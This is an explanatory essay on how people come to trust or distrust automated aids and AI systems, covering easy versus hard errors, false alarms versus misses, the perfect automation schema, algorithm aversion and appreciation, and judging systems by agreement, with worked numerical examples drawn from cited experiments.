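People who distrust such an aid on difficult trials seem to reason that a system that fails at something easy will also fail at something hard. This reasoning is usually sound about people. Suppose nine colleagues in ten are competent and get 99% of easy cases and 80% of hard cases right, while the tenth gets 80% of easy cases and 55% of hard cases right. An operator who hasn't seen a new colleague's work should expect her to get 77.5% of hard cases right. One mistake on a hard case lowers that estimate to 75%, but one mistake on an easy case lowers it to 63%, because competent colleagues rarely get easy cases wrong.

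A colleague who makes mistakes on easy cases will probably make them on hard cases too, because general competence affects both. A machine's easy errors may have a cause that doesn't affect hard cases. For example, a detector trained mostly on cluttered images might miss a target on an empty background but still find camouflaged targets better than any person. But if it missed the easy target because its lens was dirty, it will probably miss the camouflaged ones too. An operator who doesn't know the cause has some reason to be wary, but she is wrong to be as wary as she would be of a colleague who made the same error.

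The operator may also notice automation errors more when the task is easy, as *Learning From the Slips of Others* argues. If nobody tells her which answers were right, she can recognise a miss only when she has found the target herself. In the example above, she would notice 19 of the 20 easy misses but only 12 of the 20 difficult ones, and would conclude that the first aid was wrong more often. She could reason correctly from the misses she noticed and still be misled, because she did not notice them all.

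According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people who find a task hard may also depend more on an aid, sometimes even when they would do better alone. People would then be more likely to depend on an aid that errs only on difficult trials, both because its errors are hard to see and because they occur when people feel most in need of help.

### Language models

Language models have made this problem more common, because they can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people generalise from a model's right and wrong answers to other questions. People generalised in consistent ways that a computer program could predict, but the models' actual strengths did not always follow the same pattern.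 A more capable model such as GPT-4 could therefore do worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose to give it, especially when mistakes had serious consequences.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. A user gives a model only the questions she expects it to get right. The small model has rarely impressed her, so she gives it 100 questions, and it gets 95 right. The large model has impressed her by answering some hard questions, so she gives it 400, and it gets 360 right. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 1, the large model scores 320 and the small one 90. If a wrong answer subtracts 10 points instead, the large model scores −40 and the small one 45. She would then be better off with the small model unless she became choosier about what she gave the large one.

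There is also evidence that people expect a model to behave much as a person would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to the average human choice than to the model's. The study covered choices rather than errors, so it supports the idea only indirectly.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested easy errors more directly in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool with prompts of their own, and a correct diagram earned them 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone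 who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool, so the best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who cared only about the expected payoff and fully trusted their own prompts would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. Participants lowered their bids much less than the odds alone would justify as errors increased, though they may have doubted their prompts.

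The average bid was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected easy errors to put people off more, and their sample was large enough that they had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 5 cents.

This result fits the explanation that easy errors matter because people notice them. Participants saw every outcome, earned 10 cents for each one they predicted correctly, and then saw a summary, so they could hardly overlook the hard errors. But the study differed from the target-detection experiments in many other ways. The average bid also doesn't show whether people bid less for the kind of diagram the tool had got wrong.

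Other evidence supports the idea that people who see a system fail at easy tasks infer that it will fail at hard ones. Anthis and colleagues cite studies by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss in which people gave lower estimates of accuracy after errors on tasks labelled easy. In their own experiment, easy errors also lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than hard ones did, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Perhaps easy errors damage a system's reputation but don't much affect whether people use it, particularly when people can see exactly how often it fails.

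Anthis and colleagues suggest that trust depends on how clearly people can see where a tool will fail, and that a humanlike pattern of errors is only one way to make this clear. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and cannot hold a conversation, but people still trust its sums because they already know what it is for.

### Acting on an alarm and trusting silence

Besides how easy the case was, it matters whether a system that watches for an event misses events or gives false alarms. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes two responses to such systems. Compliance is acting on an alarm. Reliance, in a much narrower sense than usual, is taking no precautions while there is no alarm. Yamani's *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025) gives the example of a smoke detector. People comply with it when they leave the building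 because it goes off, and rely on it when they stay in bed because it is quiet.

A well-informed operator's compliance with alarms should depend on the share of alarms that are true, which false alarms lower. Her reliance on the system's silence should depend on the share of silences that are correct, which misses lower.

The share of alarms that are true also depends on how common the event is. Suppose two detectors each examine 100,000 cases, 1% of which contain the event. Detector A catches 99% of events and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other cases, while Detector B catches 60% and gives a false alarm in 0.5%.

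| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| **Events caught** | 990 | 600 |
| **Events missed** | 10 | 400 |
| **False alarms** | 4,950 | 495 |
| **Share of alarms that are true** | 17% | 55% |
| **Share of silences that are right** | 99.99% | 99.6% |
| **Share of all cases right** | 95.0% | 99.1% |

System A is better than B at telling events from non-events, with a d′ of about 4.0 against 2.8. Yet five out of six of A's alarms are false, because non-events outnumber events 99 to 1. An operator is right to trust B's alarms more than A's, but would be wrong to trust B's silence more, since B misses 40 times as many events.

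B also has the higher overall reliability, but that figure means little when events are so rare. A detector that never gave an alarm would be right in 99.0% of cases, more than A and almost as many as B. A makes 390 fewer misses than B but 4,455 more false alarms, so it is the more capable detector if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

A's alarms may be worth answering even though most are false. Ignoring them all would avoid 4,950 wasted responses but miss 990 events. That makes sense only if missing an event is less than five times as bad as responding to a false alarm.

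A's designers could also make its alarms more believable by raising its threshold. If its internal signal follows the usual bell curves of signal detection theory, they could cut its false alarms to B's level and still catch about 92% of events. A would then catch more events than B with no more false alarms, and about 65% of its alarms would be true. So operators may distrust a good detector because of where its threshold is set, which is much easier to change than the detector itself.

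### Collision alerts in airliners

TCAS, a collision-warning system for airliners, tracks nearby aircraft and alerts the crew when one might come too close. Pilots underused early versions because they felt there were too many alarms, even though the designers had accepted some false alarms for the sake of safety and crews were trained to handle them.

When an event is very rare, even a very good detector will give mostly false alarms. Suppose a dangerous conflict occurs on one flight in 100,000, and the system catches every one but also gives a false alert on one flight in 1,000. Only about 1% of its alerts would be true. Many pilots could go a whole career without seeing a true alert, and from their experience the system would seem useless.

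These pilots would be right to think that any given alert was probably false, but wrong to ignore it, because a collision is far more than a hundred times as bad as looking for the other aircraft or, in most cases, briefly changing height. So their disuse of the alerts could be a mistake even if their trust in each one was well calibrated. But designers cannot count on every tired crew to make this comparison, and each false alert takes attention from other work. Test pilots of a US Air Force system that takes over the controls to stop an aircraft flying into the ground likewise based their trust partly on its lack of nuisance activations.

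### When distrust of alarms spreads to silence

If compliance and reliance were independent, false alarms would lower only compliance and misses would lower only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. The students used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One of these imperfect aids gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but missed no failures, while the other missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

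Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm when their aid was prone to false alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid and 0.37 with the miss-prone one. False alarms had lowered their compliance, but misses had not. Dixon and colleagues think students with the false-alarm-prone aid were checking the gauge before they responded. These students still accepted about a third of the false alarms, and they detected failures less well than students with no aid.

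False alarms also lowered reliance. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But they tracked clearly worse than students with the perfect aid, even on trials without an alarm or a failure, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. The miss-prone aid appeared to reduce only reliance.

Some of this gauge-watching may have been sensible. A student who expects to check the next alarm can do so faster if she already has a rough idea of the reading. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that these students took longer to decide. The explanation is still possible, since they might have taken even longer if they hadn't been watching the gauges. The false-alarm group also heard 72 alerts and the miss group only 8, so the noise alone may have disrupted their tracking.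 With at most eight students per group, a small effect of misses on compliance could easily have gone undetected.

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) made false alarms and misses equally easy to notice. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3. Before each image, they saw a red cue if the system predicted a target and a green cue if it did not. After each answer, they learned whether they had been right. In two groups, 90% of green cues were correct, and red cues were correct 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. In the remaining two groups, 90% of red cues were correct, and green cues were correct 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other.

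The accuracy of the green cues did not affect how readily people followed the red ones. But when only 75% of red cues were correct, people gave no weight to the green cues, although 90% of those were correct. This is harder to justify than watching the gauge, because a right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, whichever kind of error it was, and people did worse than they would have by following every cue.

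Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any doubt about the system makes them unwilling to rely on it when it raises no alarm. This would be a reasonable habit in an airport or on a ship, and students may have applied it to a task whose buttons were labeled "threat" and "no threat".

### Do false alarms cost more trust than misses?

These experiments measured behaviour, and findings on trust itself conflict. Sanchez (2006) reviewed several of these findings in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*. In a 2001 driving study by Gupta, Bisantz and Singh, people trusted a skid warning less when it was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses. Dixon and Wickens found the opposite in 2003, when people in a drone simulation rated a false-alarm-prone aid as more reliable than a miss-prone one, though both were right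 67% of the time.

The two studies tested slightly different things. As Sanchez points out, the "false alarms" in the driving study were warnings that came too early, and the "misses" were warnings that came too late. The drone operators had other tasks to do, and an aid that missed failures forced them to keep returning to the gauges, so its errors may have seemed more burdensome. Sanchez also criticises studies that give people no way to check an alarm. People in those studies can show distrust only by ignoring the alarm, whereas people who can check it usually do so instead.

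*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, a recent study of pharmacists who check pills with an AI system, states as a general finding that false alarms reduce trust less than misses. This would make sense in a pharmacy, where a false alarm causes a brief delay but a miss may lead to a patient getting the wrong drug. No single ranking is likely to hold across jobs, because the consequences of each error vary so much.

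False alarms and misses may lower trust by about the same amount when they are equally easy to notice. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. The unreliable aids were right 70% of the time and made only false alarms, only misses, or a mixture. Both kinds of error lowered trust by a similar amount compared with a perfect aid. But people complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one, as Meyer's analysis would predict.

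A study of underwater mine detection also found no difference in trust. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) showed sonar images of the seabed to 70 people, mostly students. Half of them were told the false alarm rate. A recognition system drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. Each person used it at two settings, which gave false alarms in 12% and 24% of the images without mines. The setting with more false alarms missed fewer mines, so both were right 83% of the time.

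The researchers had expected more trust at the lower setting but found no significant difference. Participants who did not know the false alarm rate became more willing to report a mine when the system gave more alarms, so the setting could affect their answers without significantly changing their trust.

Equal trust was probably the right response here. Half of the images contained a mine, so 87% of the boxes were correct at the lower setting and 79% at the higher one. When the system drew no box, it was right 80% of the time at the lower setting and 88% at the higher one, so accuracy rose for images without a box by about as much as it fell for boxes. Participants also got no feedback once the real trials began, and Knocton and colleagues note that novices may mistake a false alarm for a mine, while trained sonar operators would be quicker to spot the error.

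At sea, very few images are likely to contain a mine. If 1% did, operators would have to check about 16 boxes to find one mine at the lower setting and about 27 at the higher setting. The laboratory comparison cannot show whether operators would still trust the two settings equally in those conditions.

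## Expecting perfection and trusting oneself

Trust may depend on who made an error as well as on what kind of error it was. According to a well-known hypothesis, people expect machines to be almost perfect, and therefore forgive a person's mistake more readily than the same mistake by a machine. An operator who has seen an aid fail might then prefer a human adviser's judgement or her own, even when it is worse than the aid's. Most experiments on this idea compare a system with a person, so they offer only indirect evidence about cases where operators trust the less capable of two systems more.

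### The perfection hypothesis

Mary Dzindolet, a psychologist at Cameron University, and three colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2002, in *The perceived utility of human and automated aids in a visual detection task*. It was meant to explain why people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but rejected the automated aids more often. They proposed that people have a "perfect automation schema", which leads them to expect too much of a machine at first and to give its errors heavy weight because they violate that expectation. In three further studies, which Dzindolet's group published in 2003, students at first considered an aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless they had an explanation of why it might err.

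High expectations alone would not lead people to trust a machine less than an equally good colleague. Someone who expects more of the machine should lose more trust in it when both make mistakes, but should end up trusting both about equally. To end up trusting the machine less, people must also draw a different conclusion from its errors than from the colleague's.

Suppose an operator believes that machines either work or are broken. She thinks there is a 95% chance that a new machine works, in which case it is right 99% of the time, and a 5% chance that it is broken and right half of the time. She therefore expects it to be right about 97% of the time. She thinks a new colleague is equally likely to be right 90% or 70% of the time, so she expects 80%. The machine and the colleague then each make one mistake. Her estimate for the colleague falls to 75%, but her estimate for the machine falls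 to 63%, because a working machine would rarely make a mistake.

Her reasoning is sound if machines are like that. A pocket calculator that gets one sum wrong is probably broken. But a statistical forecasting model or an image classifier makes occasional errors even when it is working as well as it can, so one error doesn't show that it is broken.

There is some evidence that this all-or-none belief matters more than high expectations do. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a 2019 article, describes a questionnaire that measures the two separately. The two scores were only weakly correlated, and only all-or-none beliefs predicted how far people's trust fell after errors.

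### Soldiers in the grass

Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe the task behind much of this research. Students looked at about 200 slides of the countryside around Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, each for three-quarters of a second. About half of the slides contained a camouflaged soldier. After the students said whether they thought a soldier was present and rated their confidence, they saw the answer from a "contrast detector", a program that supposedly scanned the picture for signs of a person.

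At the end, some students learned how many errors they and the detector had made. All the students then chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count on ten randomly selected trials, with a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each right answer. Of the students who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% chose their own decisions. In a similar study by Moes and colleagues, 67% did so although the aid had made half as many errors as they had.

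This was clearly the wrong choice, but it cost little. If a student was wrong on 20% of slides and the detector on 10%, choosing herself lost her an average of one 50-cent coupon. Some students may have been willing to give that up to be paid for their own work.

The result was different when students saw the detector's verdict before deciding. In another experiment with the same slides, the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and students knew which. Their error rate was 27% when the detector was wrong and 13% when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that these students were more prone to misuse than to disuse. The figures show that the detector influenced the students' answers, but not that they relied on it too much. A student who sensibly followed a 90% accurate detector on every slide would be wrong exactly when it was, which would look like extreme misuse on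 this measure.

The choice at the end of the first task is also a weak test of the perfection hypothesis, because students were choosing between the detector and themselves. Those who rejected the detector may have expected too much of it or overrated their own eyesight. When students explained their choice in writing, 23% said they trusted the detector less than they trusted themselves, which fits either account.

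### Expert and novice labels

If high expectations make errors more damaging to trust, describing a system as excellent could backfire. Researchers can test this by giving people the same aid with different descriptions.

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss had 41 students look for targets in simulated radar images. All the students used the same automated aid, but under two names. For some it was the "Super Contrast Detector", supposedly a highly advanced system with superior test scores, and for the others it was the "Contrast Detector", supposedly obsolete and with inferior scores. For each image, the aid displayed a confidence level that there was a target, and this figure matched the actual share of images with targets. After every answer, students learned whether they had been right.

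The label made no significant difference when the images were clear. When the images were poor, students whose aid was labeled "advanced" followed it more closely, judging by the number of targets they reported in each set of 24 images.

| Aid's stated confidence | Images with a target | Targets reported, "advanced" aid | Targets reported, "obsolete" aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **75%** | 18 | 20.3 | 17.8 |
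| **50%** | 12 | 15.7 | 12.8 |
| **25%** | 6 | 9.0 | 10.1 |

The difference in the last row was not significant, though it points the same way, since a confidence of 25% means that there is probably no target. In the top row, the students with the "advanced" aid were not necessarily making a mistake, because anyone who could see nothing in the image did best to report a target all 24 times. The responses in the middle row are harder to defend, because a confidence of 50% gives no information about whether a target is there. Yet students reported about three more targets when this message came from the "advanced" system, and they gave more false alarms.

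So the better label led to more compliance, even after dozens of trials with feedback. Spain and Bliss did not ask participants to rate their trust. They suggest that an expert system might lose more trust when it makes errors because people expect more of it, but they did not test this.

A 2007 study by Madhavan and Wiegmann comes closer to a reversal. Participants screened luggage with advice from a human or an automated adviser, labelled as an expert or a novice. When the advisers were only 70% reliable, errors reduced participants' use of the "expert" automation relative to the "expert" human. But this was a drop in use, and the comparison was with a person rather than a less capable system. Participants rated their trust in automation higher than their trust in humans throughout.

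None of these studies found that a better label made people trust an aid less, though it could in principle. After one error, the operator with all-or-none beliefs would put an "advanced" machine at 63%, but she might still put an "obsolete" one at 75% if she had never expected much of it. For this to happen, the label would have to change her idea of how machines fail, not just how often they fail.

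Labels can also show whether people prefer an adviser simply because it is human. In *Who's the real expert here?*, participants chose a route for a military convoy through an area with roadside bombs and insurgents, with advice from a human and an automated system labelled with different levels of expertise. They were biased towards the human, and preferred the automated system only when it was labelled as far more expert.

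*The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) varied the adviser's label in a simulated X-ray task, calling it an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Each participant received perfect advice, then advice with errors, then perfect advice again. People trusted the human expert most, the AI next and the human novice least, and they judged the advisers' reliability in the same order. Trust fell after errors and then recovered, and people forgave all three advisers equally.

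The order could help explain the older results. If an AI ranks between an expert and a novice, comparing it with an ordinary fellow participant will seem to show that people expect a lot of machines, and comparing it with a specialist will seem to show the opposite. The equal forgiveness is a more serious problem for the perfection hypothesis, which predicts that the AI should lose more trust than either human. Rieger and colleagues conclude that people have an "imperfect automation schema" instead. That conclusion may be too general to draw from one online experiment with one task, but the experiment tested the perfection hypothesis fairly directly and contradicted its prediction.

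### Avoiding a model that has erred

The best-known evidence that people lose trust in machines that make errors comes from research on forecasting. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with a total of 2,367 participants. In three of them, participants played a business school admissions officer. They saw eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the applicant's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. In the other two studies, participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers.

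Before the forecasts that counted, each participant saw how the model had performed, how they themselves had performed, both or neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. In one of the admissions studies, the choice was instead between the model's forecasts and another participant's.

The model was more accurate than people in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and almost twice as large in the airline task. Of the 741 people who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of people who had seen it do better, although the difference for this group was not significant in one of the airline studies.

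Participants also rated their confidence in the model's and the human's forecasts from 1 to 5. The table covers the four studies that included a group with no experience of either.

| | Model: seen neither | Model: seen both | Human: seen neither | Human: seen both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Admissions, self or model** | 3.04 | 2.63 | 2.70 | 2.66 |
| **Airlines, first study** | 3.40 | 3.29 | 2.85 | 3.03 |
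| **Airlines, repeat study** | 3.75 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 2.90 |
| **Admissions, other person or model** | 3.30 | 2.87 | 3.11 | 2.97 |

Confidence in the model fell, while confidence in the human hardly changed. But people remained more confident in the model in the airline task, and ended up about equally confident in both in the admissions task. They showed little sign of trusting the human, the worse forecaster, more than the model. The preference for the human appeared in their choices, since most of those who were equally confident in the two forecasters still bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform.

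Participants had good reason to lose confidence in the admissions model after seeing it perform. The instructions described it as sophisticated, but its forecasts missed by an average of 23 percentiles. If applicants' ranks are spread evenly, answering "50th percentile" every time would miss by an average of 25, so the model was barely better than that by this measure. The participants' own forecasts were worse, missing by about 27, and they should have lost confidence in themselves too.

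Some of them had an excuse, because by chance the model did no better than the human in the forecasts they saw. In the first admissions study, this happened to about a third of the people who saw both forecasters make the 15 practice forecasts. In the airline task, where the model's advantage was much larger, it happened to only about one person in ten.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) cites Sanders and Manrodt's survey of 240 firms as evidence that the problem extends beyond the laboratory. Many of the firms did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made smaller or fewer errors. The survey can't show that the algorithms reduced the errors, because well-run firms may forecast better anyway and also be more likely to buy software.

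### A chance of being exactly right

People may also avoid a good model because each further unit of error bothers them less than the one before. Dietvorst and Bharti proposed this explanation, called diminishing sensitivity, in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error* (2020), which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 20 and 22.

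Suppose forecaster A always misses by 4, while forecaster B is equally likely to be exactly right or to miss by 10. B is worse on average, with a mean error of 5. But if displeasure grows as the square root of the error, the order changes:

- forecaster A: √4 = 2
- forecaster B: ½ × √0 + ½ × √10 ≈ 1.58

Someone who feels this way prefers B, and would keep preferring it until its bad forecasts missed by 16. At that point B's average error would be 8, twice A's.

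Dietvorst and Bharti found that people preferred methods with more variable performance when other things were equal, and that they chose between methods by how likely each seemed to produce a near-perfect answer. People were also less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict. In such domains the best algorithm is consistently a little wrong, while a person's guess seems to have some chance of being exactly right.

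This preference for B can be reconciled with the idea that operators put more trust in a machine whose errors they can predict. A predictable error helps an operator only if she can correct it, as she can when a controller always overshoots by the same amount. The preference for B arises when she knows the size of A's errors but not their direction, so she can't correct them. Moreover, Dietvorst and Bharti studied which method people choose rather than which they trust more, and someone may choose B for its chance of a perfect answer while considering A more trustworthy.

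Choosing B can also be reasonable. In the airline studies of 2015, a perfect forecast earned $1, and the payment fell by 15 cents for each rank of error until it reached zero. Forecaster A would earn 40 cents every time. B would earn $1 half of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 50 cents. Under those rules B is the more capable forecaster, because a large error costs no more than a moderate one. Many real tasks are like this, such as guessing the combination of a safe. In others, such as estimating how much fuel a flight needs, large errors are disproportionately bad, and preferring B would be dangerous.

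This defence does not apply to the participants in 2015, because the model would have earned them more than their own forecasts did under the actual rules. In the larger airline study, the model would have earned them an average of 49 cents, while their own forecasts earned 30.

### Self-confidence

An operator deciding whether to use a system compares it with herself, so her choice depends on her self-confidence as well as her trust in the system. Lee and Moray's 1994 article on the pasteurisation plant centred on this comparison. It reported that operators tended to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and to switch to manual control when their self-confidence was higher. Operators also differed in their general preference for one mode or the other. Dzindolet and colleagues add that participants in this research rarely changed how they allocated a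 task within a session, even after a fault, so they seem to have compared trust with self-confidence less continuously than Lee and Moray's finding suggests.

More recent experiments support the rule. Patton ran three, one in a simulated warehouse and two in which participants identified hostile ships. In all three, automation use was related to the difference between trust and self-confidence. In the warehouse, use did not differ between two levels of task difficulty, but self-confidence did not differ either. The first ship experiment had four levels, and use differed between the easiest and the hardest. In the last experiment, participants' perceived workload influenced how much they used the automation.

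If operators decide whether to use a system by comparing their trust in it with their confidence in themselves, they can use the less capable of two systems more while still trusting it less. For example, a plant operator might have a pump controller that is right 80% of the time and a heater controller that is right 90% of the time. She gets the pump right 70% of the time by hand and the heater right 95% of the time, so she should switch on the pump controller and run the heater herself. A researcher who looked only at use would conclude that she trusted the worse controller more, although she may have ranked them correctly and made the best use of both.

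People who overrate themselves misjudge how they compare with automation. In a 1993 study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, people preferred themselves to automation whose performance was identical to their own. Neither high expectations of machines nor a difference in accuracy can justify this preference, though people may reasonably value being in control or knowing the reasons for a decision.

One of the algorithm-aversion studies shows the effect of self-confidence more directly. Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for every forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth and others by stricter rules. The lenient rule raised people's confidence in their own forecasts from 2.67 to 3.20 on the five-point scale but left their confidence in the model about the same. Participants under this rule were less likely to choose the model, although the model was the same. The easy target made them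 feel competent, and they overlooked that it was just as easy for the model.

Self-confidence cannot explain all of the aversion, because people also avoided the model when the alternative was another participant's forecasts. They avoided it less often than when the alternative was their own forecasts, but these were separate studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### When people prefer the algorithm

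Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, suspected that many apparent cases of distrust in algorithms were people discounting advice in general, since people also give too little weight to advice from other people. To test this, the researchers gave all participants the same advice and changed only its supposed source.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, learned that either an algorithm or earlier participants had estimated it at 163 pounds, and guessed again. The true weight was 164 pounds. They moved 45% of the way towards the advice when it came from an algorithm and 30% when it came from people. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds would have ended up at about 156 with the algorithm's advice and 154 with other people's.

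| Task | Weight on advice from an algorithm | Weight on advice from people |
|---|---|---|
| **A man's weight** | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| **The chart position of songs** | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| **Whether a stranger would like a date** | 0.38 | 0.26 |

When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result for the dating task, the researchers expected people to favour the human advice. Researchers in this field seem to have taught one another that people dislike algorithms. In another experiment, 39 of 52 people who had to choose an adviser for the weight task chose the algorithm over another participant. That choice is sensible, since a single stranger's guess is weak evidence. The results in the table are more surprising because the human advice was described as the combined estimate of many people, which is excellent advice. People gave it less than half the weight they should have, and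 came closer to the right amount when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's.

These results are consistent with the 2015 studies, because people in the advice experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and people in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model perform also chose it more often than the human. Logg and colleagues point out that other writers have cited the 2015 studies as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, which the studies do not show. According to *Choice Overload as an antidote to algorithm aversion* (2024), definitions of algorithm aversion also differ on whether the algorithm must be visibly superior and whether it must be perfect. A person who rejects an untested algorithm may therefore count as just as averse as one who rejects an algorithm she has seen outperform a human, though only the second is ignoring evidence.

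The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, as one would expect from the research on self-confidence. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

Expertise does not always have this effect. The 2019 study *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* found that professional airport screeners followed an automated aid more than novices did, both when it gave an alarm and when it did not. The professionals gained nothing from it because their detection rates were already high. Their use of the aid was unrelated to how much they said they trusted it. They may have followed it because they usually saw the same thing themselves.

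### Current AI

The newest studies still disagree about what people expect of machines. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* applies the perfection hypothesis to ChatGPT, which many early users trusted before they learned that it could invent references. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) uses the same hypothesis to explain why people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation. The students in the snowfall study did this when they estimated that a 90% reliable service was wrong 16% to 18% of the time. But their underestimation has a simpler explanation. Reliability cannot exceed 100%, so guesses about a very reliable system have much more room to be too low than too high, and even unbiased confusion will tend to produce estimates that are too low.

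Qin, Zhou and colleagues' *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. People preferred AI to humans when they thought the AI was more capable and the task did not require attention to an individual's circumstances. Otherwise, they tended to prefer humans. This fits the general pattern that people trust capable systems more, although their trust depends on how capable they think the system is. It also suggests that aversion to a given use of AI could fade as people learn what current systems can do, except where they want their case treated as unique.

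A patient who prefers a doctor to a more accurate AI for this second reason may be wrong about the AI, which might consider more of her circumstances than the doctor has time to. But she may be right that the AI's accuracy is an average over patients unlike her. To find out, she would need to know how well the doctor and the AI each do with cases like hers, which she can't learn from an overall accuracy figure.

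## Judging a system by agreement and manner

Many operators never see an accuracy figure. A college that uses a model to select students, for example, waits years to find out how the admitted students do, and never finds out how the rejected ones would have done. People in this position decide how far to trust the system from what they can observe, such as whether it agrees with them and how it communicates. Either can lead them to trust the worse of two systems more.

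### Agreement with one's own view

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three experiments with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the first, 301 participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. For each of 30 dates, participants read 22 facts, such as the two people's ages and how attractive that person had found the other. They made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then made a final one. They never learned whether they or the model had been right.

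In a pilot study, people were confident about the first 20 dates, and at least 80% of them gave the same answer to each. This majority answer was right for 14 of the 20. Lu and Yin gave each group a version of the model that matched the majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these dates. All three versions were right on 14 dates, so they differed in agreement with the majority but not in accuracy. On the last ten dates, which people found hard to judge, the three versions made identical predictions.

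People followed the model more on those last ten dates if it had agreed with them more on the first 20. When it disagreed with them, people in the 100% group switched to its answer more often than people in the 40% group, by about half a standard deviation. People in the high-agreement groups also thought the model was more accurate and competent, and trusted it more. They followed it more whether it was right or wrong.

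The versions were equally accurate, so this is not a reversal, but they were not equally useful. For example, a participant who always gives the majority answer would learn nothing from the version with 100% agreement, because it repeats all her answers, including her six mistakes. The version with 40% agreement gives the same answer as her on eight dates, where both are right, and a different answer on the other 12, where each is right on six. She could use its disagreements to find the 12 answers that need a second look, yet people trusted this version least.

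### How the worse system can win

Operators who judge systems by agreement can also favour a clearly less accurate one. Suppose an operator is right 70% of the time in a yes-or-no task. System A is also right 70% of the time and makes mostly the same mistakes, perhaps because it learned from past decisions of people like her. System B is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to hers.

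| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 65% | 63% |
| **Both wrong** | 25% | 3% |
| **Only the operator right** | 5% | 7% |
| **Only the system right** | 5% | 27% |
| **System right** | 70% | 90% |
| **System agrees with operator** | 90% | 66% |

If the operator judges the systems by how often they agree with her, she will trust A more, even though B is more accurate. Relying on A instead of B also means she gets more cases wrong. When A disagrees with her, it is right only half the time, so she gets 70% of cases right whether she follows it or not. When B disagrees with her, it is right about 79% of the time, and she would get 90% of cases right by always following it.

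Agreement is a reasonable guide when the system's errors are unrelated to the operator's and she is right more than half of the time. If she is right with probability *a* and the system with probability *s*, they should agree in a share *as* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*) of cases. She can turn this around to estimate the system's accuracy:

*s* = (agreement − (1 − *a*)) / (2*a* − 1).

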